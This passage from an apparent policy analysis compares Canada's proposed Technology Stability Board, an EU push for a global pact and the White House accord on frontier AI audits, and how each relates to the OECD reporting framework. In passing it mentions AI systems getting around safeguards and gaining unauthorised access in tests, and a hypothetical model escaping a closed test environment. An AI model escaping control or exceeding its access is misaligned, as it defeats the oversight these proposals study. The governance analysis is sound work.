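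It is unclear whether the board's staff would test the models themselves or only review tests by developers and national institutes. Running tests would require specialists, a lot of computing power and access to unreleased models, but the board could review others' tests mainly from documents. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice already write similar documents for the AI Office.

Canada has been cautious about its own role. On 23 September, The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reported that Solomon was "absolutely advocating" for regulation alongside Canada's partners, but suggested that Canada was not taking a leading role. The government has since become more insistent. In November, Carney called the lack of global governance on AI an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026). On 3 December,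 Solomon told reporters at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that countries needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). Canada does not appear to have published a charter, a budget or a list of members for the board.

The board's clearest public support comes from outside government. In the November open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to back the board. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also signed the letter.

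### How far the likeness to the Financial Stability Board holds

The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the banking crisis, and Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors from the G20 countries, including the United States and China, and a few other places. It is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. Its members agree on recommendations, promise to put them into national rules and review each other's progress.

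Each year the board also publishes a list of banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system. National supervisors then make these banks hold more capital. If a bank refuses, its national supervisor deals with it.

Some of this would suit AI. Governments could start a similar board without waiting years for a treaty, and it could publish a list of the models that need the most attention. China could also take part, as it does in the Financial Stability Board but not in the G7 or the OECD.

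Solomon also wants his board to evaluate individual models, whereas the Financial Stability Board doesn't examine individual banks or approve their products. In this respect, his board would be more like an international version of the UK's AI Security Institute.

The Financial Stability Board also relies on national supervisors with legal powers over banks. The EU's AI Office is the nearest equivalent for frontier models, but most of the leading developers are in the United States, where federal oversight is mostly voluntary. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the US Commerce Department's AI centre evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Without American support, Canada's board would have to ask the same companies for the same voluntary access, and it could offer them less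 in return than the US government can.

### Twenty countries at the UN, and an American refusal

On 22 September, the day of Solomon's talks with the G7, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, Finland, Norway, Ireland, South Africa and Turkey, issued a joint statement on AI during the UN General Assembly. According to The Canadian Press, they wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when models reach certain levels of capability.

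This is close to what Canada wants, so the 20 countries are the most likely members of its board. But they promised only to explore the idea. On the same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI.

A smaller group made more specific promises on 9 November. The joint declaration published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere, but not Google, Meta or xAI. The signatories promised:

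- a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, based on existing frameworks
- publication of the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format
- a shared public repository, which could include risk assessments and the results of stress tests
- compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent outside evaluation

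The second promise is the most useful because the OECD's form has no place for test results. But the declaration sets no deadline for the first publication, and the companies could disagree with outsiders about which findings are too sensitive to publish. The list of signatories remains open, but only two of the G7 countries were on it.

### The EU's campaign for a global agreement

In her State of the Union speech on 16 September, Ursula von der Leyen called for "pacing" the development of frontier models because they could be so disruptive. She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

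Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a number of researchers and company leaders now also think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing down soon. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. In October, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described the launch of Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI development.

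The Commission renewed its efforts after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the US midterm elections in November. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, EU officials hope that a weaker Trump and a voter backlash against technology companies will make a global pact more likely. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance, though it would take time. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

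Each forum has a drawback. The G7 is small enough to agree on details, but China is not a member and the United States can block a text. The G20 includes both countries, so an agreement there would be more valuable but harder to reach. The UN would give the pact the widest support, but Trump has already rejected such a scheme there.

The election result may help the EU less than its officials hope. Congress cannot negotiate an international agreement on the president's behalf, and a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Congress could pass a domestic law on frontier AI, but Trump could veto it. Such a law still seems more realistic than a pact in the next two years, and it would give the EU an American regulator to cooperate with.

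Members of the European Parliament gave von der Leyen's speech a mixed response. Sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Their point holds for the speed of development, because the Commission's powers over models on the EU market give it no clear way to stop a training run in California.

The EU has more influence over how companies test and document their models, as American companies showed by signing its Code of Practice. A pact on shared tests and incident reports would build on this influence, whereas a pact on slowing down would need the consent of the United States and probably China. The Commission does not appear to have published a draft showing which kind it wants.

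### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, a week after his speech at the UN. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House's later statement lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

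The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The accord had no deadlines. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

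| Layer | Task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems | Plan by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
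| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three and make sure problems are fixed | Aims to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The last date is less firm than the others. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have the committee meet by then.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told reporters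 that the accord was only "a start".

California law already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it provides for fines. It doesn't require an outside audit. The accord adds that requirement but sets no penalty for a company that skips the audit.

### The three designs on the same points

| | Canada's board | EU pact | White House accord |
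|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Developers, presumably, before a release | Not settled | The company's own teams and its auditor |
| **To whom** | The board | Not settled | A committee of the company's board of directors |
| **Who verifies** | The board, through its own tests or a review of others' tests | Not settled | An auditor that the company hires |
| **If a company refuses** | No penalty proposed so far | Not settled; the AI Act's fines apply in the EU | No penalty |
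| **Countries involved** | Canada has approached the G7 and other G20 members | The EU wants as many as possible | The United States only |

Suppose a developer finds in February 2027 that its next model escapes from a closed test environment in two of 50 attempts. Under the accord, its internal team, auditor and board committee should all hear about the result, but the company could still release the model. Under Canada's proposal, an international board would examine the model before release, though Solomon has not said whether the board could delay the release. A signatory of the EU Code would already have to include the result in its model report to the AI Office. An EU pact might let other governments see that report, but nobody has yet proposed this in detail.

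The US accord has the weakest design of the three proposals, because everyone who receives a report works for the company or is paid by it. But it is the only one likely to change what companies do by the end of January. Canada and the Commission have more ambitious plans, but neither has yet produced rules that a developer could break.

### Whether the audits would verify the OECD reports

An outside auditor could check whether a company's answers are true, which the OECD does not do. Suppose the auditor finds that a company's monitoring tool raised 40 alerts about agents reaching the internet, and that staff dismissed 38 of them without stopping the test. The company could still truthfully tick the box for monitoring on the OECD form, but the auditor would know that the monitoring had made little difference.

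Under the accord, however, the auditor reports to the board committee. None of the published commitments requires the company to send the findings to the OECD, the government or the public, so a hospital or ministry reading the OECD report would still see only the ticked box.

The companies have to hire their auditors by the end of December, but their minimum standards are not due until a month later, so an auditor hired in December has little to audit against at first. Each company could also write standards that it already meets.

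Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, asks who will audit the auditors and calls this a "giant loophole" in the accord (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain business from stricter rules on who may do the work. Still, the comparison with financial audits supports her, because the accord has no rules like those that govern them. Companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, but the law sets standards for the work, limits who may do it and usually requires listed companies to publish the auditor's opinion.

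On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, and presented them as meeting its commitments under the US accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this claim plausible and praises the choice of assessors. But he points out that the agreements give evaluators less access than employees have, although Sam Altman had promised equal access on 12 September. The accord does not define how much access an evaluator needs, so a company can satisfy it with either arrangement.

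Cotra thinks talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could prove or disprove. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

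Cotra is right about the hardest questions, since no auditor can currently certify that a model will never turn against its developer. But several of the accord's controls are easier to check. An auditor can find out whether a test environment is connected to the internet, who receives an alert at night and whether that person can stop the test. In the Hugging Face case, it would have been useful to ask these questions in June.

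Her argument also suggests using the OECD's form to report audit results. The form already contains standard questions, and an auditor could check many of the answers if the OECD asked for more precise ones. The OECD could then add a field for a company to state which answers its auditor has examined, when, and with what result. Bogen and colleagues recommended part of this in January 2026. Few companies had an auditor then, but six large ones should have one by the end of December.

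### The G7 under an American presidency

Canada is probably hurrying partly because the G7 presidency is about to change. The United States, which rejected a "globalist scheme" at the UN, will set the G7's agenda from January 2027.

A Technology Stability Board is therefore unlikely to become a G7 project in 2027. Canada could instead take it to the G20, which the United Kingdom is due to chair that year, or start with the countries that signed the November declaration. A small group could begin quickly. Its main weakness would be access to models, although OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the declaration and could give the group a model to test without waiting for Washington's approval.

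The American presidency need not harm company reporting. The Trump administration has approved G7 texts that support the OECD's framework, and it has no obvious reason to end a voluntary scheme in which American companies are prominent. Neglect is the more likely danger, because if ministers stop mentioning the framework, the OECD can keep the website running, but companies such as Meta will feel even less pressure to file.

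The United States could also offer the accord to the other G7 members as a model, much as the White House commitments of 2023 contributed to the Hiroshima code. A G7 version could extend outside audits to Mistral AI, Cohere and Sakana AI. The other governments would have good reason to ask for something in return, such as a public summary of each audit.

It is hard to say how open Washington would be to such a request, as it has kept its own arrangements fairly private. In August, the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish its framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

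### What each design would mean for the OECD framework

Canada's board is the most likely of the three to use the OECD's questionnaire as a common form. A new body with few staff would save time by starting with questions that many companies have already answered. Carney also has experience with this approach, because he chaired the Financial Stability Board when it set up the task force that produced the 2017 climate reporting framework. But the new board could not evaluate a model from the OECD's current form, so it would also need a confidential form for each model.

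The effect of an EU pact would depend on where countries negotiated it. In the G7, negotiators would probably build on the Hiroshima process, since the United States has already accepted it. The OECD's questions could then become the public part of a larger system that also includes confidential reports and some form of verification. A UN agreement would be more likely to bypass the OECD, because China is not a member and countries such as Thailand and Kenya would have little reason to adopt a form that their own companies could not file.

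As it stands, the White House accord bypasses the framework because companies keep their reports internal. The administration could easily change this by asking the six signatories to file with the OECD and name their auditors. This would bring in Meta and xAI, neither of which has filed. It would also fit the administration's preference for voluntary measures, although the White House has shown no sign of considering it.

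The November declaration may affect the OECD sooner than any of the three proposals. Its signatories named the Hiroshima process among the efforts they wanted to build on, but did not say who would run their public repository. If the OECD ran it, readers could find a company's procedures and test results in the same place. Companies would have to keep two public records up to date if the signatories built a separate site, and some might drop the OECD's questionnaire.
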